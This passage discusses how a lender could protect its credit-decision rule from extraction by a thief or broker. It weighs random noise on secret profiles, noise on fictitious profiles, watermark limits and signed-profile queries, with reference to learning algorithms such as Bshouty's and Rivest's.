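Suppose the lender has a rule that is correct for 90% of applicants. The lender uses a secret key to select 20% of profiles and decides those by pseudorandom coin tosses. An efficient thief can then agree with the lender on at most about 90% of new profiles, because it can guess only half of the tosses correctly. But if the rule is equally accurate on the selected profiles, the lender's own accuracy falls to 82%. A thief who recovers the rule despite the noise still has a copy that is correct for 90% of applicants, so the defence protects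 only the coin tosses, which are useless for predicting repayment.

The lender could instead restrict the coin tosses to profiles that no real applicant has. Its decisions would then be as good as before, and no efficient thief could make a functionally equivalent copy if there were too many such profiles to buy a label for each. This would not affect a broker who wants free predictions for real applicants. The lender also could not count on finding traces of these odd labels in a suspected copy. *SoK* cites work showing that watermarks, which are marks meant to identify a stolen model, do not reliably survive extraction.

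A more practical option is that the lender could answer only if a credit bureau or employer has signed the applicant's profile. The broker can't sign a profile it has invented, so it can get labels only for real people. This takes away the membership queries that Bshouty's method for trees and the monotone DNF learner need, but it also makes it harder to test how a rejected applicant could change the decision. The broker can still use methods that learn from ordinary applicants, such as Rivest's greedy algorithm for decision lists.
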